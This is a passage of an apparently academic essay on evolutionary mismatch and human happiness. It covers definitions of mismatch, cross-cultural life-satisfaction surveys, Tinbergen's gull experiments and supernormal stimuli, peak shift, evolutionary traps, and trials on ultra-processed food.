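| Case | New harm, compared with the old environment | Trait no longer does what it evolved to do | Fitness below the possible maximum |
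|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle hatchling on a lit beach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse in a house without cats | No | Yes | Only if the house could be better still |
| Person who eats too much sugar | Yes | No, because sugar still supplies energy | Yes, if it lowers fitness at all |
| Rainforest tree in poor soil | No | No | Yes |

The tree example comes from Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*. Most plants would grow better with more nitrogen, so on Morris's account the rainforests are badly mismatched to the soils they evolved in. Morris accepts that his definition is broad. The more serious objection is that it explains nothing, because calling the tree mismatched only means that it does less well than it could because its surroundings are less than ideal. By contrast, past selection explains why the turtle hatchling follows light, and the new lamps explain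 why doing so now kills it.

Egeland (2024), in *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty*, objects that Cofnas's account of mismatch misses traits that cause harm by doing exactly what they evolved to do, such as a liking for sweet and salty food when both are cheap. He imagines a drug that suppresses this liking. On Cofnas's definition, the mismatch would begin when people took the drug and their diet improved. Cofnas's account does, however, separate two kinds of failure that matter for feelings. In one, an experience misrepresents the facts, as when antifreeze tastes like food. In the other, a person sees the facts correctly but responds in a way that no longer helps, as when someone notices that a stranger is richer and feels as crushed as if the stranger controlled his food supply.

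Lloyd and colleagues' scheme suits the question about happiness best, as long as the measure of harm is explicit. Bourrat and Griffiths show that every claim of mismatch needs such a measure, because such a claim compares how well an organism does in its actual environment with how well it would do in a reference environment, and "well" can mean fitness, subjective wellbeing or something else. They also distinguish evolutionary mismatch from the errors that even the best rule produces in familiar but uncertain conditions, such as the false alarms of Nesse's impala. Humans would therefore feel much useless fear even if they still lived in the environment in which they evolved.

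### When fitness and welfare give opposite answers

Sexual desire raised fitness in ancestral environments because sex often led to children. With contraception, people can satisfy the same desire without having any. Suppose that women in a foraging population raised 1.1 daughters each on average, and that women with the same desires in a modern city raise 0.7. This is a mismatch in terms of fitness, but the women in the city face fewer dangerous pregnancies and can decide how many children to have, so the same desire may serve their welfare better than it served the foragers'.

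Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, list very low fertility alongside loneliness and chronic anxiety as problems that mismatch helps to explain. Loneliness is bad for the lonely person almost by definition. Low fertility is bad for someone who wanted more children, but it takes a separate argument to show that it is bad for someone who did not. Conversely, Lloyd and colleagues count a disease of old age as a mismatch because it causes suffering, even if it barely affects fitness.

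Egeland also asks how much worse a trait must do now than in the past to count as mismatched. If a trait is enormously beneficial now and was only slightly more beneficial in the past, it seems odd to call it mismatched. He therefore proposes a stricter sense, in which fitness was above replacement level in the ancestral environment and is below it now. The claim that modern life makes people unhappy is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean that city dwellers are a little less happy than foragers were, or that they are unhappy. An average of 7 out of 10 today against 7.2 in the Pleistocene would support only the weaker claim.

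### What a mismatch claim has to show

Some claims about evolutionary mismatch have passed strict tests, though critics often dismiss such claims as "just-so stories". For example, aquatic insects look for water to lay their eggs in, but many lay them on solar panels. Lloyd and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Horváth and colleagues, who suspected that the insects were following polarised light. They measured the light reflected from panels and from water, and gave several species a choice between surfaces. The panels polarised light more strongly than water did, and the insects preferred them. When the researchers added white borders that did not polarise light, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

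This study identified the trait, the old cue, the new source of the cue and the harm, and it showed that removing the cue removed most of the attraction. Lloyd and colleagues ask for similar evidence in every case, though they treat confirmation as a matter of degree. Applied to human happiness, their requirements look like this:

| What the claim has to establish | For "modern life makes people unhappy" |
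|---|---|
| The population | Residents of rich cities, everyone who works for wages, or everyone who does not forage |
| The trait, with some evidence that people inherit it | Something that produces unhappiness, such as sensitivity to rank |
| The trait's presence and effects in the old environment | Evidence from archaeology, living foragers and related species |
| The new feature that causes trouble | For example, constant news of other people's success |
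| The mechanism of harm | A path from that feature to low mood that poverty or illness does not explain |
| Greater harm than in the old environment | Comparable measures of feeling from people in something like the old conditions |

Most versions of the claim fail at the second row. Unhappiness is an outcome, like the clogged arteries that Lloyd and colleagues discuss. Clogged arteries may have been rare among foragers, so the trait that evolved must be something else, such as an appetite or a way of storing fat, which leads to the disease only when combined with a modern diet. "Modern life" is also vague, since it includes anaesthetics as well as traffic. Bourrat and Griffiths treat the old environment as a weighted average of all the conditions that shaped the trait, rather than as one place, and the weights differ from one trait to another.

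The mismatch argument is stronger when applied to rank. In Rayo and Becker's model, envy responds to what a neighbour's success reveals about what one could have achieved. The success of a stranger on another continent reveals almost nothing about this, but it may hurt anyway. Yong and colleagues propose a similar but broader hypothesis, in which large populations, inequality, broken-up communities and exaggerated displays of status make people feel that they face more competition than their ancestors did. This feeling leads some to pursue status obsessively and others to become hostile or withdraw. Their paper is a conceptual review that offers a mechanism and predictions but does not test them.

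They also warn against counting every unpleasant feeling as mismatch. People evolved to grieve after a death and to feel anxious about real threats, so a rise in anxiety during a war or a recession does not by itself show a mismatch.

### Why many traits keep working

Mismatch explains why traits stop working in new environments, but Egeland asks why so many keep working. Charles Darwin remarked on people's "great power of adapting" their habits to new conditions, yet selection has no foresight, so it can't prepare an animal for conditions none of its ancestors met. Some evolutionary psychologists conclude that adaptations depend on features of the world that recurred for generations, and that anything useful they do in other conditions is a by-product.

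Egeland replies that change itself can recur. The immune system makes varied antibodies at random, then makes more of those that work against the current invader, so it can deal with parasites it has never encountered. It evolved this way because parasites kept changing. The climate and landscape of East Africa also varied greatly during the last ten million years, and Egeland argues that this plausibly favoured larger brains and flexible behaviour in human ancestors. He calls a trait *mismatch resistant* if it is relatively unlikely to become harmful as conditions move away from those in which it evolved. A trait qualifies only if it has not been harmful on balance across all the environments the population has lived in since the trait evolved. Resistance comes in degrees, and a good record is some reason to expect a trait to keep working, but does not guarantee it.

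A fixed liking for a particular cue should go wrong more easily than a feeling that adjusts to local conditions. The movable reference point in Rayo and Becker's model is a good candidate for resistance, because it works even in an environment that no ancestor encountered. But Egeland measures resistance by fitness, so a reference point that keeps people working hard at any level of wealth might be very resistant in his sense and still do little for their welfare.

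### Comparing societies

Nobody measured happiness in the Pleistocene, so researchers use today's small-scale societies as a partial substitute. The largest such survey, reported in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, who rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The average across sites was 6.8, although most sites had estimated cash incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 among farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala.

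In the Gallup World Poll, by contrast, no country with a GDP per person under $4,500 averaged above 5.5. Galbraith and colleagues fitted a line relating income to satisfaction for each set of data. At an income of $1,000, the line for small-scale societies gives about 7.4, and the line for Gallup's countries gives about 3.8. Part of this gap comes from how the questions are worded. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, and in the same countries, a question about satisfaction has recently produced answers about one point higher. The difference is larger where incomes are low, but it would have to be several times the average to close the 3.6-point gap.

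The survey is good evidence that people can be satisfied with their lives without being rich, but much weaker evidence of mismatch. The researchers chose the sites to study local knowledge of climate change, and the inhabitants farm, herd and fish as well as forage. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and some households owned televisions, motorbikes or mobile phones. Average satisfaction was 8.0 or more at five of the six Latin American sites and at none elsewhere, and the seven African sites averaged 5.6. Distance from ancestral life would not obviously produce this regional pattern. The village people lived in explained far more of the variation in their satisfaction than their household wealth did, but the researchers could not say which features of the villages mattered.

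Studies of people who forage, or did until recently, have reached different results. Frackowiak and colleagues, in *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, reported greater happiness than a Polish sample. Reyes-García and colleagues (2021), in *Happy just because*, surveyed 474 adults among the Baka, the Punan and the Tsimane' and found life satisfaction only slightly above neutral. Later writers sometimes cite both studies as evidence of high wellbeing. Even the Hadza are an imperfect guide to the past, since they live beside states, farmers and markets.

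Basilico (2026), in *Gatherer ancestry associated with national happiness*, uses an atlas of 1,265 societies, 103 of which lived mainly by gathering, and the languages spoken in each modern country to estimate what fraction of the country's population descends from gathering societies. He compares this fraction with average happiness in the World Values Survey, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In a regression on 100 countries that controls for income, the coefficient is 13.58, with a standard error of 3.0. The association remains after controlling for continent and for several features of ancestral societies.

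The coefficient is suspiciously large. Gatherer ancestry averages 0.048% across the countries and reaches 1.26% at most. The coefficient implies that the country with the most gatherer ancestry is happier than a country with none by 0.17, about a sixth of the whole scale. Average happiness is about 0.7, so if every descendant of gatherers in that country were perfectly happy and everyone else were average, the national figure would rise by only 0.004, too little for the descendants' own happiness to account for the result. Basilico suggests that the culture of gathering societies may have spread beyond their descendants, but a few countries with unusually high values could also produce the association for unrelated reasons.

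Basilico also reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in gatherer ancestry is associated with an increase in happiness of roughly 55% of a standard deviation. He uses a standard deviation of 0.4% for this calculation but gives it as 0.18% when he describes the data. With the smaller figure, the effect falls to about 27%. Ancestry from hunting societies shows a weaker association, which disappears once he controls for continent. This is some evidence against the view that the foraging way of life in general explains the result.

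Even if the association were sound, it would not support genetic mismatch. People whose ancestors gave up foraging most recently have had the least time to adapt to farming and cities, so they should be the most mismatched to modern life and, on the pessimistic view, the least happy. Basilico's hypothesis is about the survival of helpful customs, not genetic mismatch.

### Comparing lifestyles within one country

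O, Aspden and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the gap*, measured mismatch in individuals. They wrote statements about everyday life, asked British adults recruited online how far they agreed with each, and used the answers to reduce the list to 36 items. These cover social media use, vanity, social support, the home environment, romantic and sexual relationships, physical activity and diet. The three main studies included 1,901 people. In the last study, with 552 people, the total score correlated at −0.53 with a standard questionnaire on mental wellbeing. It accounted for 28% of the variation in mental wellbeing, 12% in physical health problems and 10% in self-rated general health.

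A correlation of −0.53 is large by the standards of such research, but the social support items alone give −0.52. The correlations for diet, social media use and vanity are weaker, at −0.30, −0.24 and −0.10. Nearly every theory of happiness predicts that people with little support will feel worse, so the strongest result hardly distinguishes mismatch from other explanations. It is also unclear what causes what, because people with depression often withdraw from friends and stop exercising. And since the same people rated both their lifestyles and their wellbeing, a gloomy mood could have lowered both ratings.

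A deeper problem is the choice of items. O and colleagues set out to measure harmful departures from ancestral life, so the scale leaves out helpful ones such as hospitals. A score based on things researchers expect to be harmful will probably correlate with harm, even if evolution has nothing to do with it. In a small pilot study, 15 people rated how adequately each statement showed whether a person's environment was "natural" or "unnatural". The average rating fell short of adequate for 88 of the 89 statements. O and colleagues decided that the idea had been too abstract for the participants and kept only the clarity ratings.

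The total score was almost uncorrelated with how urban people's surroundings were (correlation 0.02). O and colleagues had expected little connection, because towns provide healthcare as well as crowds. The result suggests that city life as a whole is too broad a category for a mismatch claim, though it doesn't show that cities are harmless. A lonely person on a farm may be further from ancestral conditions, in the respect that matters, than someone in a tower block with relatives on the same floor.

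### Does high reported happiness show a good fit?

The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven argues in *Life Is Getting Better* (2010) that modern society suits human nature well. He treats happiness as a biological signal of how well a person is thriving. Pleasant feelings encourage an animal to carry on and unpleasant ones hold it back, so an animal that feels bad most of the time is probably not doing well. People can also sum up their feelings and report them. Veenhoven therefore infers that if people in a society live long and say they are happy, their surroundings must suit their abilities, even if nobody can list everything a good fit requires.

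Veenhoven combines life expectancy with average happiness to estimate how long and happily people live. If life expectancy is 80 years and average happiness is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, people can expect 60 happy years. In a comparison of 143 nations between 2000 and 2008, people lived longest and most happily in the most modern ones, and both figures had risen over the previous decade in most of the modern nations. Veenhoven accepts that the move from foraging to farming made life worse, but he thinks industrial society has more than made up for the loss.

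*Happiness as a Signal of Good Fit with Human Nature*, published in a Cato Unbound exchange, grants that nature has no incentive to keep people happy, but says it does have one to guide them to "the right ponds". Western societies meet basic needs better than any before them and, according to the paper, also provide plenty of challenge and variety. This view is close to Spencer's, but it draws on survey data rather than anecdotes.

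The models of Rayo and Becker and of Robson and Robalino count against Veenhoven's inference from a nation's high average happiness to a good fit with human nature, because in them average happiness does not stay higher when conditions improve. If feelings worked entirely like that, a high national average would be weak evidence of fit. Lasting differences between nations suggest that adjustment is incomplete, so Veenhoven's argument could still hold, but these differences may reflect culture and the wording of questions as well as living conditions. Galbraith and colleagues found no significant relation between national income and life satisfaction in the latest World Values Survey, which covers fewer countries than Gallup's poll.

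By contrast, Nesse has suggested that mismatch may contribute to high rates of anxiety and depression, and Cofnas cites the psychologist David Buss among those who think that novel features of modern life harm health and wellbeing. High average life satisfaction does not refute these views, because a minority can suffer badly while most people are satisfied, and someone satisfied with life overall can still lose sleep over a stranger's remark.

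A mismatch can also persist in an organism that thrives. Plants capture carbon with an enzyme called RuBisCO, which evolved before the atmosphere contained much oxygen. Oxygen interferes with the enzyme. Lloyd and colleagues point out that RuBisCO still has this weakness, but other traits have evolved to limit the damage. They compare these traits to human remedies for mismatch, such as glasses for people whose eyes developed indoors. Similarly, Veenhoven could be right that modern people do well, and Nesse right that some of their feelings misfire, if medicine, wealth and safety compensate.

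The broad claim that modern life makes people unhappy has little support at present. Most people in rich countries report being satisfied, and people in the small-scale societies in the largest survey are no happier on average. Narrower claims, such as that comparing oneself with more people causes lasting distress, are more plausible, and researchers could test them.

### Observations that would decide between them

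Veenhoven and the pessimists can agree that foragers were happier than early farmers. They disagree about whether foragers were also happier than people in rich industrial societies, and surveys of farming villages can't settle that question. A better study would use the same method to ask foragers and city dwellers about their moods through the day, and would compare people with similar health and similar losses in the family. Veenhoven's view predicts that city dwellers will report moods at least as good as foragers' before the results are adjusted for health and bereavement. A pessimist could accept that result if foragers reported better moods after the adjustment, since vaccines could then explain the city dwellers' advantage.

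Researchers could avoid many of the differences between cultures by measuring villagers' feelings before they move to a city and for several years afterwards, and comparing them with similar villagers who stay. If Veenhoven is right, the movers' mood should improve as their living conditions do. If people need relatives nearby, loneliness should rise among those who leave their kin behind and stay high after the novelty of the move has worn off. It should rise much less among those who move with their families.

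An experiment could change one suspected cue and leave the rest alone, as the white borders on the solar panels did. Researchers could randomly assign some social media users to see posts only from people they know in person, and others to see the usual mixture for the same number of minutes a day. If comparison with strangers makes users less happy, the first group should feel better than the second. If the first group feels no better, but a third group that spends less time online does, then lost sleep or lost time would be a more likely explanation than mismatch.

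Researchers could also rebuild the lifestyle scale to measure how far people's lives differ from ancestral life, whether or not the differences are harmful. Anthropologists who had not seen any wellbeing data would choose the items, which would include painkillers, central heating and contraception as well as takeaway food. If people who scored higher were still less happy after allowing for income, health and social support, that would be the best evidence so far that distance from ancestral conditions is itself bad for people.

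## Supernormal stimuli in animals and people

A *supernormal stimulus* is an exaggerated stimulus that triggers a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. Solar panels, for example, attract insects looking for water more strongly than water does. If human pleasure works the same way, some products could please people more than anything their ancestors encountered, and the extra pleasure would not be evidence of extra benefit. Supernormal responses are well established in animals, although the most famous experiments were messier than textbooks suggest. The evidence about people is mostly about what they eat and what they will pay, which don't directly measure enjoyment.

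### Gull chicks and their parents' beaks

Newly hatched herring gulls peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow beak, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In 1937 the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe published a test of this in which he showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one in natural colours and one with the red patch painted yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest pecked 66 times at the first head and 26 times at the second. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, suggested extending the test to patches of other colours and in other positions.

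Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on animal behaviour, ran such an experiment with cardboard heads. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, though biologists often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen blamed his method, because he had shown the chicks the red-patched head more often than the others and they could have lost interest in it.

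In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, it did not come first. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen had therefore explained his odd result correctly. However, he never ran the full experiment with equal presentations, although he later described it as if he had.

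Carel ten Cate also wrote an essay on how this happened. According to its abstract, reproduced by his former student Machteld (2013), Tinbergen's accounts of the study moved further from the data with each publication, including on when and how he had done it. According to a 2009 *Nature* news story quoted on the photo blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, Tinbergen did compare red and black patches shown equally often, and used the results to correct the original figures. He disclosed the correction at first but left it out of his 1951 and 1953 books.

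All of this concerns the colour of the patch. The supernormal response comes from other experiments, which Tinbergen published with Albert Perdeck in 1950. The model that drew the most pecks was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip, which looked very little like a gull. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009) did, using a closely related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*.

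Ross-Smith hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent. In 30 seconds, they pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod and 17.1 times at a flat card model of an adult's head, a difference of about 27%. To find which features were responsible, she showed one group of 22 chicks card heads with a single feature of the rod added, and another group of 22 card heads with three of the rod's four features.

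| Feature of the rod | Pecks at a head with only this feature | Pecks at a head with the other three features |
|---|---|---|
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |

The stripes made the most difference in both groups, and the red colour probably came second. Making the bill longer or thinner did little by itself. The rod's advantage over an ordinary card head differed between the groups. The first group pecked at the rod 20.9 times and the card head 10.4 times. The second group pecked at them 22.0 and 20.1 times, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Ross-Smith suggests that the chicks in the second group saw so many attractive models that they pecked more at everything.

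It is also unclear what the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, so the red patch looks long and narrow. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside of the head, but it drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the side view. Chicks of several species whose parents have no red patch also respond to rods, including the laughing gull chicks in Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*.

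Ross-Smith found more support for the idea that the rod looks like food. Small worms and fish can be thin, reddish and banded, and her chicks tended to choose food with these features. She also cites a 1981 study in which chicks called out to models of a parent's head but were fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking them vigorously. If the chicks took the rod for a worm, it was not an exaggerated parent. But Ross-Smith could not rule out that the response is an accident of how the chicks' nervous systems work. A strong response to something artificial, such as a high number of pecks, doesn't by itself show which natural thing the object has replaced or whether the animal enjoyed anything.

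### Outsized eggs

Gulls will sit on many rounded objects besides eggs. In experiments that Tinbergen published with a colleague in 1937, herring gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally well, but with an intensely red egg, they kept starting to sit, then stopping to peck at it. The egg's shape prompted them to sit, but its colour prompted them to peck, because gulls throw red objects out of their nests. If a gull managed to sit, it settled, because it could feel the egg and the colour no longer had any effect.

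Tinbergen's student Gerard Baerends greatly extended this work in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he painted about two hundred fake eggs with different patterns and also made glass eggs, square eggs and giant eggs. He and his students swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. In one test, they recorded which of two eggs on the rim of the nest a gull rolled back in first. Gulls often chose eggs larger than any they could lay. Ross-Smith lists greylag geese, oystercatchers and pied flycatchers among the other birds that respond more strongly to eggs of exaggerated size or colour than to normal ones.

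Popular accounts describe more dramatic scenes. *Playing on our instincts*, a Harvard Gazette article about a book by the psychologist Deirdre Barrett, describes birds with lightly speckled eggs that fell off huge polka-dotted fakes while trying to incubate them. This behavior clearly doesn't help the birds. But an egg-rolling test records only which egg a bird chooses, and a gull that prefers a slightly oversized egg might still hatch its own.

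The preferences also have limits. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the rod, pecking rose from 13.3 pecks at 1 millimetre to a peak of 18.6 between 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at 12 millimetres.

### Why a preference can go beyond the natural range

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, attributed such responses to a lack of past selection against them. If a gull's eggs are 65 to 75 millimetres long and the smaller objects in and around its nest are mostly pebbles and broken shells, gulls that prefer larger objects waste less time on pebbles and leave more chicks, so the preference spreads. No gull in the past encountered an egg 120 millimetres long. A gull that would have preferred such an egg therefore did as well as one that would have ignored it, and selection did not prevent the preference from continuing to increase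 with size beyond 75 millimetres.

Learning can produce a similar effect within a single life. Suppose a pigeon gets grain for pecking at a bar 50 millimetres long and nothing for pecking at one of 40 millimetres. On the traditional explanation, the reward creates a tendency to peck that spreads to bars of similar length, and the lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back that spreads in the same way. If both spread as bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, and the second is 60% as strong as the first, the pigeon's overall tendency to peck at a bar of length x is

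e^(−(x − 50)²/200) − 0.6 × e^(−(x − 40)²/200).

This tendency is 0.64 for the 50-millimetre bar that earned the grain and 0.70 for a 53.5-millimetre bar the pigeon has never seen. It is stronger for the longer bar because that bar is a little less like the rewarded one but much less like the unrewarded one. The tendency falls to 0.53 at 60 millimetres and 0.13 at 70 millimetres.

Psychologists call this *peak shift*, because the strongest response moves away from the unrewarded stimulus and past the rewarded one. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe the resulting preference as "directional, but limited". The simple subtraction above may not be the right mechanism. It predicts a slightly larger shift when the two training stimuli are closer together, but *Generalization of color by chickens* reports experiments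 in which poultry chicks showed a smaller shift after learning to tell similar colours apart than after learning an easier distinction.

Ethologists, who study animal behaviour in its natural setting, have usually treated supernormal responses as inborn, while experimental psychologists have studied peak shift as a product of training. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed both literatures and found no difference in principle between the two effects. Similar patterns occur in animals as different as insects and birds. Most changes to a familiar stimulus weaken the response, and only changes in particular directions strengthen it.

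A preference can therefore exist before anything in nature satisfies it. Male least auklets, a small seabird, have no crests, but Ross-Smith cites an experiment in which females preferred males that had been given crests. Other preferences may have first evolved for a different activity. Females of several fish species are drawn to red males, perhaps because red is a sign of nutritious food. If males then evolve the colour, selection begins to act on the preference too, because choosing a red mate now affects the offspring.

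If pleasure follows the same rule, selection does not ensure that feelings about stimuli outside the ancestral range are good guides to value, because those feelings never affected whether our ancestors survived. They might still indicate something useful by chance. The sweetness of a boiled sweet is hardly outside that range, since honey is about four fifths sugar and people ate it long before there were confectioners. But sweet things are now cheaper and more plentiful, so people could eat far too much sugar even if their liking for it never exceeded the natural range.

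### When animals prefer what harms them

Biologists call it an *evolutionary trap* when a change in the environment leads animals to choose an option that is worse for them than others available to them. Male jewel beetles in Australia, for example, try to mate with discarded beer bottles, which are brown, shiny and dimpled like a female's wing cases, but much larger. The males fertilise no eggs while they do this, and ants sometimes attack them.

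In 2006, the ecologists Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto set out what researchers must show before they call a habitat a trap. Animals must prefer it to another available habitat, or like both equally, and they must do worse there by some reasonable measure of fitness, such as the number of young raised. Showing preference requires evidence of choice. Finding many animals in a bad habitat is not enough, because stronger rivals may have driven them there.

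The solar panels meet all three conditions, because the insects prefer them to water and eggs laid on a panel die. The gull chicks meet only the first, since half a minute of pecking at a rod did them almost no harm. Barrett gives another example in *Supernormal Stimuli* (The Scientist). Female chickadees prefer males with high crests, who tend to be the largest and healthiest. When researchers put small pointed caps on undersized males, the females preferred them to fitter males without caps. This shows a preference for a misleading signal, but to show a trap, the researchers would also have to find that the females who chose capped males raised fewer or weaker chicks.

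According to the Harvard Gazette article, animals differ from people because overstimulation is not present in nature, so an animal that escapes from the laboratory returns to natural stimuli and normal responses. But the beetles and the insects on solar panels show that wild animals encounter human products too. Supernormal stimuli can also evolve without human involvement. A cuckoo chick's foster parents work hard to feed it, although it is unrelated to them. The chick has a large, colourful mouth and an intense begging call, and several studies that Ross-Smith cites suggest that the foster parents find these more stimulating than the begging of their own young, though at least one study contradicts this.

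A researcher studying people has to decide whether the third condition refers to fitness or welfare, because the two can lead to opposite conclusions, as they do for contraception. If it refers to welfare, the pleasure itself may count. A hedonist judging whether cream cakes are a trap must weigh the enjoyment of eating them against the later illness, and for someone who eats one a month the enjoyment is probably greater.

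### The dispute over human superstimuli

In *Supernormal Stimuli*, Barrett (2010) argues that people should trust their instincts less and their intellect more, and that the most important step is to recognise a supernormal stimulus on sight. She applies the idea to a wide range of things, including, according to the Harvard Gazette, fast food, pornography, cute toys, television, business, war and intellectual pursuits. She recommends government regulation where supernormal stimuli may threaten public health, though she does not think all of them cause problems.

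Some of these examples fit the definition much better than others. Pornography has a clear natural counterpart and exaggerates identifiable features of it, such as the number and variety of apparent partners. Cartoon characters have larger eyes and rounder heads than any baby. War is a harder case. People in small groups presumably feared and fought hostile strangers, but it isn't obvious what a modern war exaggerates, or whether soldiers and voters respond to it more strongly than their ancestors responded to a raid. Calling war supernormal adds little to saying that old fears can have terrible effects in large societies with modern weapons. The same questions would apply to a chatbot that is more patient and flattering than any friend.

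Philosophers have also objected, more generally, that writers on human superstimuli rely on a theory of instinct that ethologists have largely given up. In Tinbergen's 1948 account of the theory, innate behaviour is always a response to only a few *sign stimuli* in a situation. Each innate reaction has its own mechanism in the nervous system, the *innate releasing mechanism*, which responds only to those signs. The reaction is typically a *fixed action pattern*, a stereotyped sequence of movements.

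In one of Tinbergen's examples, an English robin defending its territory will attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin, which has a brown breast. Most ethologists no longer think that even animal behaviour works this way. The theory therefore can't support conclusions about shopping or television, such as the idea that an advertiser could set off human desires with a crude exaggeration.

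The critics would keep the idea of a superstimulus but base it on later research into how animals generalise from one stimulus to another, such as the work Ghirlanda and Enquist reviewed. The claim about people would then be that specialised mental mechanisms, each of which deals with a particular kind of problem, may respond too strongly to inputs outside their usual range. The critics also argue that exploiting a bias in a species with culture is substantially different from exploiting one in a species without it, which limits how far the animal cases apply to people.

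Tinbergen described an experiment in which experience made male cichlid fish highly selective in courtship. A male reared in isolation would court very simple models, even a silvery ball, while males reared among their own kind never courted any model, however accurate. The experienced males still attacked crude models of rival males. People learn a great deal about food, sex and company before adulthood, so a newborn chick's response to a rod is a poor guide to what an experienced adult will find irresistible.

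Culture can also make exploitation worse. A snack company can test dozens of recipes, keep the ones that sell and start again next year, whereas a beer bottle attracts beetles by accident. But customers can read about the company's methods, and governments can tax its products. Barrett's remedies depend on abilities that beetles lack, so in practice she accepts part of this objection.

The critics also use overeating, the most popular example of a human superstimulus, but they doubt that it is the best one. People may eat too much sugary and fatty food because of how their bodies control appetite, and not because they prefer food that is sweeter or fatter than anything in nature. If so, modern food might make people overeat without giving them more pleasure than ancestral food did.

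### What people pay for and what they eat

Few wild foods are rich in both fat and carbohydrate, with milk as the main exception, but cakes, crisps and chocolate combine them. In 2018 Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues tested whether people value the combination more than either ingredient alone. Participants lay in a brain scanner and bid for familiar snacks that got most of their calories from fat, from carbohydrate, or from both. The researchers matched the three kinds of snack for calories, familiarity and how much people said they liked them.

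The participants bid more for the snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate, and brain areas involved in reward responded more strongly to them. Participants liked the three kinds of snack equally, so the higher bids did not reflect higher ratings of pleasure. The result fits neuroscientists' distinction between *liking*, the pleasure taken in something, and *wanting*, the motivation to get it. People may have learnt to want these snacks through signals that the gut sends to the brain after a meal. These signals can affect later choices without making the food taste better.

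This study is the human experiment closest to the work on gull chicks, because it compares an unusual combination with its ordinary parts. However, the researchers chose snacks that people liked equally, so they could not test whether foods with both ingredients usually taste better. Cake may well be more wanted and more enjoyable than plain bread or plain butter. All the snacks were also familiar, so the bids could reflect years of habit and advertising as well as any inherited bias.

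A 2019 trial by Kevin Hall and colleagues measured what people ate when food was free and always available. Twenty adults lived in a US research hospital for four weeks. They spent two weeks eating ultra-processed food, made mostly from industrial ingredients, and two weeks eating unprocessed food, in random order. The meals offered on both diets had the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much or as little as they wanted.

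Participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained an average of 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost the same amount on the other. Yet they did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. With only twenty participants, the trial could have missed a small difference in pleasantness, but it does not support the idea that people overate because the food was unusually delicious. They also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in them had more calories per mouthful, so they may have eaten a lot before they began to feel full.

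How much people eat is therefore an unreliable measure of how much they enjoy it. Suppose one person finishes a plate of soft, energy-dense food in eight minutes and another spends twenty minutes on a stew. They might rate their dinners equally, though the first could have eaten far more calories. If we count a pleasure's duration as well as its intensity, as Bentham did, the second person may even have had more pleasure from less food. An economist who inferred pleasure from consumption would conclude that the first person had more.

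The trial also doesn't fit the pattern of the gull experiments well. Participants did not choose between the diets, so the trial provides no evidence that they preferred the ultra-processed one, which a researcher has to establish first about a trap. Because the diets differed in texture, energy density and ingredients, no single exaggerated feature stands out the way the white stripes did when Ross-Smith removed them from the rod.

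Later work suggests that the effect depends on which processed foods people eat. In a trial that Samuel Dicken and colleagues published in 2025, 55 adults in England had food delivered to their homes for eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight weeks on a minimally processed one. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating, and people could again eat as much as they liked. They lost about 2% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and about 1% on the ultra-processed one. Processing still seems to have made a difference, but it did not overwhelm the participants' control of their appetite the way a powerful superstimulus might. These weight changes don't measure how much the participants enjoyed the food, since people can lose weight on meals they love.

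## How feelings adjust to new conditions, and where they fail to

The argument that feelings are outdated guides to value works best if selection fixed them long ago. But many feelings change within a lifetime, and some within an hour. For example, how much a person enjoys a food depends on how hungry they are and on what followed when they ate it before, such as illness. People may therefore inherit ways of adjusting their feelings as well as the feelings themselves, and those ways of adjusting could be mismatch resistant in Egeland's sense.

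### Pleasure that depends on need

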